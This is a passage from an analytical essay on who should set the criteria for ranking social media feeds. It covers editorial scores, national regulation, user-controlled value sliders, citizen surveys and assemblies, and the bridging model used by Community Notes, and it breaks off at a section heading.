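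A weakness of this arrangement is that editors rate their own stories and want them to do well. If one newsroom gives nearly everything a 5 out of 5 and another keeps 5s for exceptional reporting, the software will favour the generous newsroom. Managers could compare averages across newsrooms or have editors rate one another's stories. Listeners can complain to a state review board about a programme's accuracy or impartiality, but the board examines the broadcast, not the editor's labels.

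Such a system would be harder to extend to a social media platform. A broadcaster can label a few hundred stories a day by hand and take responsibility for each one, but a platform handles millions of posts. The people who write those posts never agreed to serve a public mission, so a retired teacher posting about the bus timetable has no duty to include voices from the scene.

### What governments require of feeds

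Some laws on ranking require platforms to favour or suppress certain content, which means the state helps set the criterion. Others require companies to explain their own criteria or to let users avoid them. A single law often does more than one of these things.

| | What it says about content | What it makes platforms disclose | What users can turn off |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms | Promote "mainstream" values | The basic principles of the algorithm; influential services must also register with the regulator | Personalised recommendations |
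| EU Digital Services Act | Remove illegal content; reduce listed risks by means the platform chooses | The main criteria for ranking and why they matter | On the largest platforms, recommendations based on profiling |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care | Protect everyone from serious harm, and children from further kinds of content | Risk assessments, at the regulator's request | Recommended posts in the default feed, once the detailed rules are in place |

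China's rules set the criterion most directly. They require services to uphold mainstream values, spread "positive energy" and present approved information in prominent places such as the first screen and lists of popular searches. Separate rules from 2020 describe the content the state encourages, starting with the political thought of Xi Jinping. Companies apply these standards, and officials can punish those that misapply them. In 2018, before either set of rules existed, regulators shut down a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, which also owns TikTok. ByteDance's founder apologised for content that conflicted with socialist core values and promised to hire thousands more people to review posts.

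On paper, Chinese users also have the right to turn off personalisation, delete the labels a service uses to target them, and complain. These rights give them considerable control over how a feed uses their data but none over the values it promotes, because the state's approved stories still appear on the first screen when personalisation is off.

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves the choice of criterion mostly to companies. Every platform that recommends content must state in its terms the main parameters it uses and why some matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create for, among other things, fundamental rights, elections, public health and mental well-being. They must reduce those risks, for instance by changing how they recommend posts, and pay for an independent audit every year.

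A platform could use an expert score to meet these duties, but it is not required to. The European Commission still has some influence over the criterion, because it can find a platform's measures inadequate and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A company that wants to avoid a fine will consider what the Commission thinks healthy debate looks like.

The largest platforms must also offer at least one way of ranking that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This lets people avoid a feed based on their habits, but not necessarily one based on an expert score, which is the same for everyone and so needs no profile. A platform could comply by ranking every post by constructiveness, and a user who switched to that feed to escape the company's influence would get a feed shaped more by the company's values than the one they left.

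Even the option to turn off a profiled feed has been hard to secure. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep the non-profiled feed they had selected. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept returning people to the profiled one.

### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The law takes effect in a year. Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells made its best-known promise in September, in *My feed, My Way*. They said platforms would have to notify users and let them choose their default feed, either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow.

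The government's statement doesn't commit to chronological feeds, though some coverage, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), has described the change that way. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but not how the service orders them. A platform might therefore be able to rank posts from a user's friends by popularity, or by an expert score, and still comply.

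The answer will depend on rules that the government has yet to finish. In September the law firm Mallesons noted in *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) that the draft law didn't mention the feed choice. The draft gave the minister a power to require "user empowerment tools", and the choice would be introduced under that power. Mallesons also thought it unclear whether a platform could offer finer controls instead of an all-or-nothing choice. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the law as passed does require such tools, and that the government is now consulting on how they should work.

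This part of the law therefore lets adults avoid a company's criterion without imposing the state's. Other parts do set criteria. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) listed material that platforms must keep from children, including content that encourages eating disorders or "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality". It also allowed the minister to add categories after taking advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. Parliament could overturn an addition, but Mallesons observed that a company could challenge one in court only for legal error, not because the minister had misjudged the harm.

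The opposition objected to this power in particular. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia argued that the power would give politicians too much control over lawful speech. The party's leader has promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the final version has a tighter definition of content that promotes hatred of women, which the minister said was not aimed at opinions about feminism.

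Some of the list is well justified, since few people would defend showing a twelve-year-old how to starve. The greater risk is how companies respond to the penalties. A platform that breaches the duty faces a fine of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and users can now sue it as well. But a platform breaches the duty by protecting people too little, so someone whose lawful post was pushed down out of caution would have no obvious claim under it, though an external complaints body may help. A company with A$4 billion in turnover could be fined up to A$200 million for protecting people too little and risks very little by pushing down lawful posts, so it will probably be cautious.

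The Australian law is also narrower than its European counterpart in one respect. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) noted in September that risks to democracy, media freedom and free expression are central to the EU's law, and thought Australia's duty was unlikely to cover them. People who distrust governments to judge political debate may welcome this, but it leaves companies freer to decide what counts as good debate.

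### Why American law protects the owner's criterion

American governments have much less power to choose a feed's criterion. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing users' views. The Supreme Court considered both in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent them back to lower courts without a final ruling. But the majority explained that the First Amendment protects a platform's expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinion.

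The Court did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, "without any regard to independent content standards". A score for constructiveness is such a standard, so a company that adopts one strengthens its constitutional claim to rank as it likes. It is harder for an American government to interfere with a feed that more clearly expresses its owner's values.

The same principle would probably defeat a law requiring platforms to promote constructive posts. Disclosure rules have a better chance, but courts could block them too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to take a position on contested subjects. If other courts adopted that reasoning, an American state might be unable to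 require platforms even to publish the rubric behind an expert score.

Officials may also try to influence a criterion by pressuring the people who apply it. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* cites as relevant *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce third parties into suppressing speech the officials dislike. NewsGuard's complaint about the advertising settlements is similar. The courts will have to decide whether the FTC was enforcing competition law or punishing a rater for its opinions.

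### Publication, appeal and audit

The owner of a large platform owes its users a justification for the criterion it sets, whatever the law allows. A company could provide much of that justification by publishing the criterion, hearing appeals and letting outsiders check its work, without giving up the choice of criterion.

Published criteria are useful only if they include the weights. From NewsGuard's points, a reader can calculate that a site prone to falsehoods could outscore a secretive one. YouTube lists good qualities without weights, so readers can't make that calculation. Companies object that publishing the details helps people cheat. It can, since a dishonest site that knows naming its writers is worth 5 points can invent some. But raters can check whether the writers exist, and a criterion that is easy to fake once people know about it probably wasn't measuring much. Companies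 can also publish what raises a score without releasing the model that detects it.

People can appeal a decision only if they know about it. The Digital Services Act gives Europeans fairly strong rights to notice and appeal. When a platform demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, the platform must tell the author and give reasons. The author can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. But demotion for a low expert score may fall outside these provisions, because a dull or angry post breaks no rule. The daughter who wrote the furious post about her mother's hospital might never learn that a model had given it 2 out of 10. Applying the same provisions to large, deliberate demotions for low scores would close this gap.

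Platforms couldn't explain every post's rank, since most posts rank low for ordinary reasons. They could let people look up the score of anything they have written and ask a human to review it. They should also record objections to the criterion separately from claims that the model misapplied it. If many people complain that the model misses sarcasm, the platform needs a better model, but if many object to penalizing sarcasm at all, it needs a different rubric, which the staff who review individual posts usually have no power to change.

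An audit can find things that no single user could. The auditor of an expert score might test whether the model gives the same post the same number in March and September, whether it treats similar posts from rival parties alike, and whether the weight in use matches the published one. These tests need data that companies are often unwilling to share. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly because the company had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

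A company's record of the versions it tested and rejected may be the most valuable thing to inspect. An outsider looking at the finished product would have seen only that Facebook demoted posts its users considered bad for the world. The test results showed that a stronger demotion worked better, and that the company rejected it because people visited less often.

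## Criteria chosen by each user

Facebook could settle for a weaker demotion of "bad" posts because only its managers controlled how strongly those posts were demoted. One proposal is to give each user that control. Someone who wants a calm feed could have angry posts ranked lower, while someone who enjoys arguments could leave the ranking unchanged. The company would then not have to defend one criterion to everybody.

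Letting users set their own criteria appeals to people worried about paternalism, because users have agreed to any criterion they set themselves. It also lets people with different views of a good life use the same platform without settling their differences. But users can choose only from the options someone offers them, and the systems built so far leave many decisions to their designers.

### A library of values

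Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, describe a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed by values the user picks from a list. They combined lists from six earlier works. Some were general theories, such as Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and others concerned recommendation software or particular social networks. The researchers then shortened the combined list in two stages:

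1. They reviewed 145 values and kept 111. They dropped values that don't describe a post, that nobody could identify from a single post, or that depend too much on personal taste.
2. They had a language model label posts from 100 users' feeds. When the labels for two values had a correlation of at least 0.6, they kept whichever value came first on the list. This left 78.

Both stages limit what a user can ask for. The first removed "Diversity of Content" because diversity is a property of a whole feed, so someone who mainly wants to hear from many sides can't request it. The second merged "Happiness" into "Cheerful". The two often appear in the same posts, but a person can be contented without being cheerful.

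To rank a feed, Alexandria collects about 70 posts that X has already selected. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, gives each post a 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen, depending on whether the post reflects it not at all, weakly or strongly. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the extension adds up the results:

score = (weight of first value × its label) + (weight of second value × its label) + …

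Suppose a user sets "Cheerful" to 1 and "Civic engagement" to −0.5. A joke that strongly reflects cheerfulness scores 2. The daughter's angry post about her mother's hospital, in which she asks people to attend a board meeting, scores −1 if the model detects strong civic engagement and no cheerfulness in it.

The labels depend on short definitions, some of which don't match the names users see. Alexandria defines "Spam, Reposts, Bots" as "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content". Under a literal reading of that definition, turning this value down would hide complaints about spam but not the spam itself. GPT-4o-mini also receives the name, so its labels may still match what users mean.

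For "accuracy", the model rates whether a post reflects a concern for correct information, but it cannot check the claim. A falsehood presented as a correction could get a 2. Kolluri and colleagues list accuracy as an example of a value they dropped because it requires outside fact-checking, yet it is in the final library.

The researchers tested the model on 12 of the values. In 81.2% of cases, it agreed with the average of five human raters about whether a value was present, and it was usually closer to that average than a single rater was. But the raters used the same definitions as the model, so this test could not have revealed the problem with spam.

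### How the menu changed people's choices

Kolluri and colleagues gave 44 people the full library and 213 others one of the six original lists. Everyone had ten minutes to adjust their feed. The table shows some of the results.

| Value | Turned up (full library) | Turned down (full library) | Average weight (full library) | Average weight (single list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 50.0% | 4.5% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
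| Wisdom | 54.5% | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Equality | 36.4% | 29.5% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| A world at peace | 38.6% | 40.9% | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Collectivism | 34.1% | 43.2% | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Spam, reposts, bots | 9.1% | 43.2% | −0.33 | −0.70 |

Peace was popular when people chose from a short list of values but had no net support when they chose from the full library. Nearly 80% of those with the full library used peace, about half of them to see less of it, perhaps because they wanted fewer posts about war. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options replace a broad value with more precise ones, such as compassion or tolerance in place of equality. That could explain why people would leave a broad value alone, but not why they would choose to see less of it.

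The opening screen may have contributed to this. People with the full library were asked to turn five values up or down, or skip them, before they saw the rest. People given a single list did not see this screen. The researchers picked the five by computer, as typical examples of different groups of values. All five, including peace and collectivism, were among the eight most used of the 78.

Participants also made little use of the finer settings. In the full library, each value's average weight almost exactly equals the share of people who turned it up minus the share who turned it down, which would be very unlikely unless nearly everyone made their changes at full strength. This is unsurprising, since they had ten minutes to set about 38 values on average, but it means that a slider can offer more precision than people use.

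In separate interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full library to a single list. All of them tried the single list first, so some of the preference may come from practice. The full library still lacked some values people wanted. Of 84 requests from people with a single list, the researchers agreed that 55 had a counterpart among the library's 78 values. The unmatched requests included wealth and queerness.

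### Nineteen sliders

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues offered users a shorter list, the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, each with a slider from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the software, like Alexandria, multiplies each rating by the user's slider setting and adds the results. Tied posts stay in X's order.

A post that contradicts a value scores 0, the same as an unrelated post. If a user sets "Tolerance" to 1 and changes nothing else, a rant against immigrants and a cake recipe both score 0 and stay in the order X gave them. The user can move tolerant posts up but can't push intolerant ones below neutral ones.

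The researchers also reworded Schwartz's terms, with help from a cultural psychologist, because users found some of them hard to follow. They changed "Dominance" to "Power", which is clear enough. But they also changed "Self-Enhancement", the group that covers achievement, power, wealth and reputation, to "Personal Growth", and many people who want personal growth would not expect that heading to include wealth.

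Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own slider settings. They let 250 X users adjust between one and five sliders, or all 19. Each user then saw four pairs of feeds, with one feed in each pair ranked by their settings and the other by X, and picked the one they thought was theirs. Users who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed more were right 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If users guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, those who had changed more than one slider recognised it in only about 23% of trials.

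This is a modest degree of control, but the test was hard because the software had only about 210 posts that X had already selected for that user. A platform that applied the sliders to all available posts could produce feeds that differ more.

The 47 people who could move every slider mostly set them in line with their own values, as measured by a questionnaire (the average correlation was 0.39). Their feeds gained more content about caring and equality than about wealth and power. Some said they had too many options, while people limited to a few sliders complained that they couldn't adjust important ones.

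A user's settings can also differ from their values. In another study, 13 people talked through their choices as they made them. One cared about preserving nature but turned that slider down, expecting people on Twitter to "amplify the worst part of it". The participant would have wanted such posts if others could discuss them with understanding. A platform would be wrong to conclude from this setting that the participant didn't care about nature. If many people who care about nature did the same, discussion of it would be left to users who enjoy arguing.

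Another participant turned up the "Achievement" slider to get posts about AI research, and also got a motivational speaker. The participant was pleased because they liked the speaker, but others found it hard to predict what a slider would do.

### MySky's definition of "constructive"

MySky has far fewer ranking settings and far more users. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team started it as GreenEarth. Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*, reported more than 60,000 daily users in August. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process as it runs.

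In a screenshot from DiResta and Kramer, the "Engaging" and "Constructive" sliders are both set to 0.50, and a third, for politics, is set to 1.0, which the panel marks as the default. Two criteria with the same setting may not have equal influence, because influence also depends on how widely the scores for each criterion vary.

The word "constructive" needs a definition too. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), a constructive post need not be polite and can be angry. MySky tries to distinguish conflict that "helps people relate across a difference" from conflict that merely provokes more reactions. This criterion protects justified anger better than warmth does, but it still reflects a particular view of what conflict is for. The daughter who posted about the hospital wants the board to answer for its decisions, and may not care whether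 anyone relates to it better afterwards. A user who turns up "Constructive" hoping for practical proposals may also get something different.

The makers are open about having aims. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, says that a good algorithm should be, among other things, controllable, transparent, informative, trustworthy and constructive. The code is public, so people who disagree can copy it and build a feed that uses a different criterion. This protects against the makers' judgement, but mainly for people who can program or know someone who can.

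### Plain-language requests and a proposed legal right

Users who can describe what they want may not need a menu. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that in October 2026 Facebook began letting people tell its software in their own words what they want to see. They can also add or remove topics from the interests Facebook has inferred. When someone marks a post as interesting or not, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The company says the feed responds immediately.

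Bluesky has gone further with Attie, which lets users build a whole feed by typing instructions. Sarah Perez of TechCrunch described it in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*.

Users can express preferences in plain language that they can't express with sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants posts about caring and the safety of society only when the subject is politics. Plain language would also let the participant who cared about nature ask for posts about it that people are discussing sensibly.

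But a user who makes a request in words can't see the definitions and weights behind the result, which a slider at least partly shows. If someone asks Facebook for "less pointless anger", its model has to classify which anger is pointless, and its ranking software has to weigh the request against the predicted chance that they will comment on a post. The user sees only the resulting feed. A platform could make such requests easier to check by showing the user how it interprets them, a few posts it would move, and the weight it would use.

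A company can also withdraw any of these controls, which is one argument for putting them into law. In 2025, Naudts and colleagues proposed a legal right to "constructive optimization". The phrase suggests a right to influence what a feed is optimized for, which would go beyond the right to switch off personalisation that Europeans already have on the largest platforms.

Such a right could take two forms. If it entitled people to choose the aim of their own feed, a regulator could enforce it without judging which content is good, by checking that the control exists, works and keeps the user's setting. It might also require platforms to let outside tools reorder more than the posts the platform has already selected, since being confined to those posts is the main technical limit on Alexandria. If instead the right entitled people to a feed that is constructive by some public standard, a court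 or regulator would have to define "constructive", and users who reject that definition would again have feeds ranked by criteria they did not choose.

### When one user's choice affects other people

Consent justifies a setting only to the person who chose it. In Alexandria's study, six of the 44 people with the full library turned up the slider for "Offensive, Abusive, Harassing Content or Behaviors". They may have wanted posts that condemn abuse, since the definition refers to "addressing" it. But if a platform offered a slider that did promote abuse, its users could not consent on behalf of the people being abused.

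The best reply is to limit what users control. A platform could apply one rule to everyone that demotes threats and posts revealing private addresses, and let users set the other criteria, including those for humour, warmth and most anger. It would have to justify that rule as protection for other people.

Readers' settings also determine who gets heard, a less obvious effect that limits of this kind don't help with. Suppose the daughter's post would reach 100 people and bring ten of them to the board meeting. If 80 of the 100 never see it because they have turned anger down, and they would have been as likely to attend as the others, only two people will come. Each of the 80 made a reasonable decision about what to read that evening, without deciding that fewer people should attend the meeting.

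Defenders of user control can rightly say of any single reader that nobody is entitled to their attention, and that people have always been free to put down a newspaper. But a newspaper reader sees the headline before turning the page, while someone with a filter doesn't know what they have missed. A feed could list a few of the posts that a setting has moved out of sight, so that users can see what they are missing.

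### Whether value-based feeds would divide the public

Kolluri and colleagues worry that people will promote only the values that fit their politics and create a new kind of filter bubble, in which they rarely see opposing views. For instance, conservatives tend to value tradition more, and liberals tend to value universal concern for others more. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by users' own answers mainly removed the other side's posts, which gives this worry some support.

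Kolluri and colleagues reply that engagement ranking already creates such bubbles and gives users no controls for getting out of them. Values may also connect people who disagree. A participant in the study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues hoped the sliders would show the other side's views without making them look monstrous. Someone who turns up "Caring" could see a conservative's post about looking after elderly parents that a feed that favors posts with angry replies would not have shown them.

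No one knows whether this happens often. The studies of both systems lasted a single session and did not measure how users felt about their opponents. A longer trial could give the sliders to a random group of users and, after several months, compare them with the other users on how many posts from the other party they see and how hostile they feel. MySky would be a good place to run this trial because it has promised open research.

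Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can turn a value down. A platform might measure how much content about tradition each user's feed contains and guarantee everyone at least the tenth-percentile amount. This would stop people from silencing a value completely. The limit might be justified, but someone other than the user has to choose the tenth percentile over the second or the thirtieth, and a user who wants no such posts would be overruled for the public's benefit.

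### Who chooses for people who don't

The most practical objection is that few people will use the controls. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge expect this, which is why they look for good defaults. Stray's August announcement gives the number of daily MySky users but not how many users have moved a slider. Even such a figure would probably overstate the general public's interest, since people who seek out a feed advertised as controllable are more likely than most to want control.

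If 5% of MySky's 60,000 daily users changed the "Constructive" setting, the other 57,000 would keep the default weight that MySky's makers chose, and the makers would still owe them a justification for it.

Controls can still help people who never use them. Journalists and researchers can criticise a weight that they can see, and the makers have a reason to choose it carefully if users might change it. Busy people could also adopt the settings of a church, a trade union or a well-informed friend in one step. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values", in which communities publish values and others subscribe to them. But somebody would have to decide which values to accept and which to show first, and Alexandria's opening screen suggests how much the second decision matters.

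A platform could instead require everyone to choose criteria when they join. It might show each new user the same 20 posts ranked in three ways, explain the criterion behind each ranking, and ask which they prefer, with none preselected. It could show the rankings in random order so that none benefits from coming first. This would take about a minute and would be much better evidence of consent than a slider the user never moved. Even then, somebody must choose the three criteria and a default for people who close the window without answering.

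## Criteria set by citizens or by agreement across political divides

The public, rather than the platform's staff, could set the default through a survey, a sample of citizens who meet to deliberate, or ratings that count for more when political opponents agree. Broadcasters and platforms have tried versions of each, though the organisation in charge has always kept part of the decision for itself.

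### How Dutch viewers influence their broadcaster's homepage

NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, uses a mobile app to ask thousands of people a day how much public value they saw in the programmes they watched. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, report that NPO turns the answers into a score and gives that score a weight in its recommendations. According to *Personalization as a public service* (2024), a notice from the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, software fills NPO's whole homepage and balances engagement against helping viewers discover something new.

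For 2023, NPO reported an average public value score of 8.2 out of 10 for its television programmes. People were rating programmes they had chosen to watch, which makes the score less impressive. Suppose 50,000 darts fans give a 9 to a documentary about a darts champion, while 1.5 million viewers give an 8 to the evening news. The documentary scores higher, even if most of the news viewers would have given it a 5.

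If most programmes score between 7.8 and 8.6, giving the scores a moderate weight will hardly change the programmes' order, so engineers who want the public's answers to matter have to stretch the scale or raise the weight. NPO decides how much viewers' ratings count, just as Facebook decided how much users' answers counted when it asked them which posts were good for the world.

According to NPO's review of 2025, its agreements with the government for 2022 to 2026 require it to report every year on its goals and results for diversity in priority genres. It must also report on what the public thinks of how it portrays women, disabled people and people with a bicultural background.

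But publishing results has not made it clear whether the broadcaster lives up to its values. *Focus op de kernwaarden*, a May 2026 report by the review committee Evaluatiecommissie NPO, found that the core values in Dutch law did not carry through clearly into how the system is run. Despite extensive annual reporting, the committee could not tell how the programmes were doing on quality, reliability, pluralism, independence and accessibility. Its criticism concerned the whole broadcasting system, but a single public value score has a similar weakness, since nobody can tell from an 8.2 which of these values viewers had in mind.

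### A national survey and a model that extends it

Meese and Herbertson want ratings from a cross-section of the public, including people who would never have chosen the item. They presented their plan for Australian news in September 2025. It has six steps:

1. Collect every article that News.com.au, one of the country's most visited news sites, publishes in a month. Keep only what any reader can see, such as the headline, picture, author and date.
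2. Have software measure features of each headline: how prominent the people in it are (judged by views of their Wikipedia pages), how emotional and how surprising its wording is, and how much it resembles clickbait.
3. Group articles with similar features and draw a sample from across the groups.
4. Ask a nationally representative panel to rate the sampled articles. Each respondent reads a short description of the public interest, then rates a random selection for personal interest, public interest and some narrower kinds of public value.
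5. Record respondents' demographics and their civic orientation, which can range from a close interest in one issue to no interest in news at all.
6. Train a model on the features and the answers, and use it to score articles that nobody in the survey saw.

After testing the scores with users, they would use them as a weight in a news feed.

Step 6 looks like the weakest. A headline accusing a named health minister over deaths at a hospital could have nearly the same prominence, emotion and surprise as one accusing a named singer over deaths at a concert. A model with only those features would give the two nearly the same score, although most respondents would probably think the first mattered more to the public. Meese and Herbertson chose these features because software can extract them consistently from any collection of articles. They acknowledge that the measure of prominence favours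 celebrities and that nobody has shown sentiment in headlines to predict much. A language model that read the whole article would assess importance better, but its own biases would affect the scores.

Such a survey may collect too few ratings from minorities to show what they think of any one article. Suppose 2,000 people each rate 20 articles from a sample of 400. Each article gets 100 ratings, and if half of them call it important, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, who make up between 3% and 4% of Australians, would supply only three or four of the 100. The researchers could still learn what they value by pooling their ratings across all 400 articles.

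Meese and Herbertson expect their method to keep majority opinion from overriding minority views on what matters. To do that, they would need to recruit extra people from small groups and keep each group's scores separate, because small groups would have little effect on a national average. They mention producing several sets of scores for different publics, which would help.

They also concede that their process is "not wholly bottom-up", because they give respondents normative frames, or ready-made ideas of what makes news valuable. They took these frames from Australian legislation, earlier research on public affairs coverage, and existing measures of diversity in news feeds. They suggest that priming, which survey researchers normally try to avoid, may sometimes be useful here, because the project aims to frame citizens' answers in normative terms.

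Giving respondents a definition is reasonable because, without one, some would take "public interest" to mean whatever interests the public. But the definition also influences the scores. If it mentions courts and government decisions, a report from parliament will score well and an article about loneliness may not, and the result will look like the nation's own judgment. The researchers could test how much this matters by giving half of the respondents a different definition, perhaps one written by a group of readers. If the scores barely changed, that would largely answer the critics' objection.

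The survey was still to come when Meese and Herbertson wrote, and they do not appear to have published any results since.

### The case for platform democracy

People answer a survey with whatever opinion they have at the time. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, proposes giving a smaller number of people the time and information to form a considered one. Ovadya calls this platform democracy, and reaches it largely by elimination:

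1. Ranking systems decide which behaviour gets attention, and people turn attention into money and power. The choice of ranking therefore affects everyone, including people who don't use the platform.
2. Companies can't be trusted with the choice, because they want profit and the goodwill of politicians who protect them.
3. Elected politicians can't either, because they could use ranking to stay in office. We don't fully trust them to write the rules on campaign money, for the same reason.
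4. Companies or governments can capture a body made up of interest groups.
5. Letting each user choose doesn't solve a problem that affects a whole country.
6. So the decision should go to people without strong vested interests: a representative sample of the affected population, who hear from experts and interest groups before they decide.

Such a body is usually called a citizens' assembly. The argument shows that the other options have faults, but not that an assembly has none. Whoever convenes an assembly frames the question, chooses the witnesses and writes the briefing. Ovadya would have neutral third parties do this, which reduces the problem, but someone still has to choose them.

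Another difficulty is that Ovadya wants the public to decide what ranking should reward, and accepts that it might reject the system he prefers. But he also advises governments that regulate ranking to require that system, and not to require chronological feeds or a free choice of ranking software unless someone shows that these don't reward division. If an assembly met after such a law passed and preferred newest-first feeds, the law would already have decided the question. Ovadya argues that some system has to run in the meantime and that engagement ranking has no better claim to be the default. That is a fair reason for a platform to try another system while it waits, but it doesn't justify requiring one by law.

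### What Meta's forums could decide

Meta has made more use of deliberation than any other large platform. Its main partners have been the British research company Behavioural Insights Team and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

| Year | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 250 Facebook users in five countries | Misleading content about climate change |
| 2022 | More than 6,000 people in 32 countries | Bullying and harassment in private virtual-reality spaces |
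| 2023 | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How AI chatbots should behave |
| 2024 | About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | AI agents that act for their users |

The Stanford forums used deliberative polling. Participants answered a questionnaire, read briefing material, discussed it in small groups by video, asked experts questions, and answered the questionnaire again. A control group answered both questionnaires without deliberating, so the researchers could separate the effect of the discussions from changes that would have happened anyway.

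These forums were serious exercises and far more representative than asking whoever turns up, but participants mostly rated proposals the organisers had written in advance. None of the forums set the criterion for a feed. The forum on climate content came closest, since a platform can respond to misleading posts by showing them to fewer people.

Meta was not bound by any of them. It chose the subjects, paid for the work and said the results would inform its policies, which did not commit it to following them. By contrast, Meta has agreed to follow its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, when the Board rules on whether an individual post stays up, but not when it advises on policy.

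From 2009, Facebook promised to treat user votes on its governing documents as binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted on a set of changes that would also end the voting system, and 88% opposed them. Facebook had about a billion users, so the vote needed some 300 million participants to be binding. The company went ahead with the changes. A random sample doesn't need such a high turnout, because 1,000 people can represent a billion.

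Governments have made firmer commitments to follow citizens' conclusions, with mixed results. Ovadya cites assemblies in South Korea and France. In 2017, the South Korean government promised to respect the conclusion of 471 citizens on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. President Moon had campaigned against the reactors, but 59.5% of the citizens favoured finishing them, and construction resumed. In France, President Macron told the 150 members of a climate convention that their proposals would go forward "without filter". He then rejected three of them outright, and his government weakened others. It was much harder to judge whether the French government had kept its word, because the convention produced 149 proposals, while the Korean citizens had answered a single yes-or-no question.

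### How bridging works

A citizens' assembly can choose a criterion but can't rate millions of posts. Bridging makes the ratings depend on agreement between opponents. Ovadya defines it as ranking that rewards content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the subject is divisive.

In his example, Igor, Alice and Bob belong to the green party, and Oscar and Wendy belong to the blue party. Because Igor tends to react as Alice and Bob do, engagement ranking shows him what they liked. The top post under bridging is the only one that people in both parties liked, even though nobody in Igor's party wrote it.

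This approach rewards content that people on both sides approve of. It does not aim to make people read their opponents' posts, which can increase hostility. It also does not require software to understand the text, so it can work in languages that models handle badly. The "bridging" feeds in Stray and colleagues' experiment instead rewarded a style of writing.

Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, is the best-known system that does reward such approval. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter described the model that decides which notes everyone sees. It predicts each rating as follows:

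predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how people rate notes in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The product at the end is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite ways, so it accounts for ratings people give out of political sympathy. The note term is how helpful the note seems after the model has allowed for the other terms. X publishes a note if this term is high enough, originally 0.40 or more.

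Nobody tells the software which party anyone supports. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom.

In this invented example, 50 people rate two notes. Forty have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1. The constant is 0.2, and every rater term is 0.

| | Raters at −1 who find it helpful | Raters at +1 who find it helpful | Average rating | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
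| Note A | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from the smaller. For Note B, it predicts 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 from everyone. An ordinary vote would treat the notes alike, but the model publishes only Note B. (The real software also shrinks the terms towards zero, so that a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score.)

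The model is less strict than the phrase "both sides agree" suggests. Suppose all 40 people in the larger group rate a third note as helpful, but only a quarter of the smaller group do. The note term is then (1 + 0.25) / 2 − 0.2 = 0.425, which is above the threshold even though most of the smaller group rejected the note. X has added other checks to the core model over the years, but it is more accurate to say that a note needs some support from its opponents than that it needs their agreement.

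### How well Community Notes works

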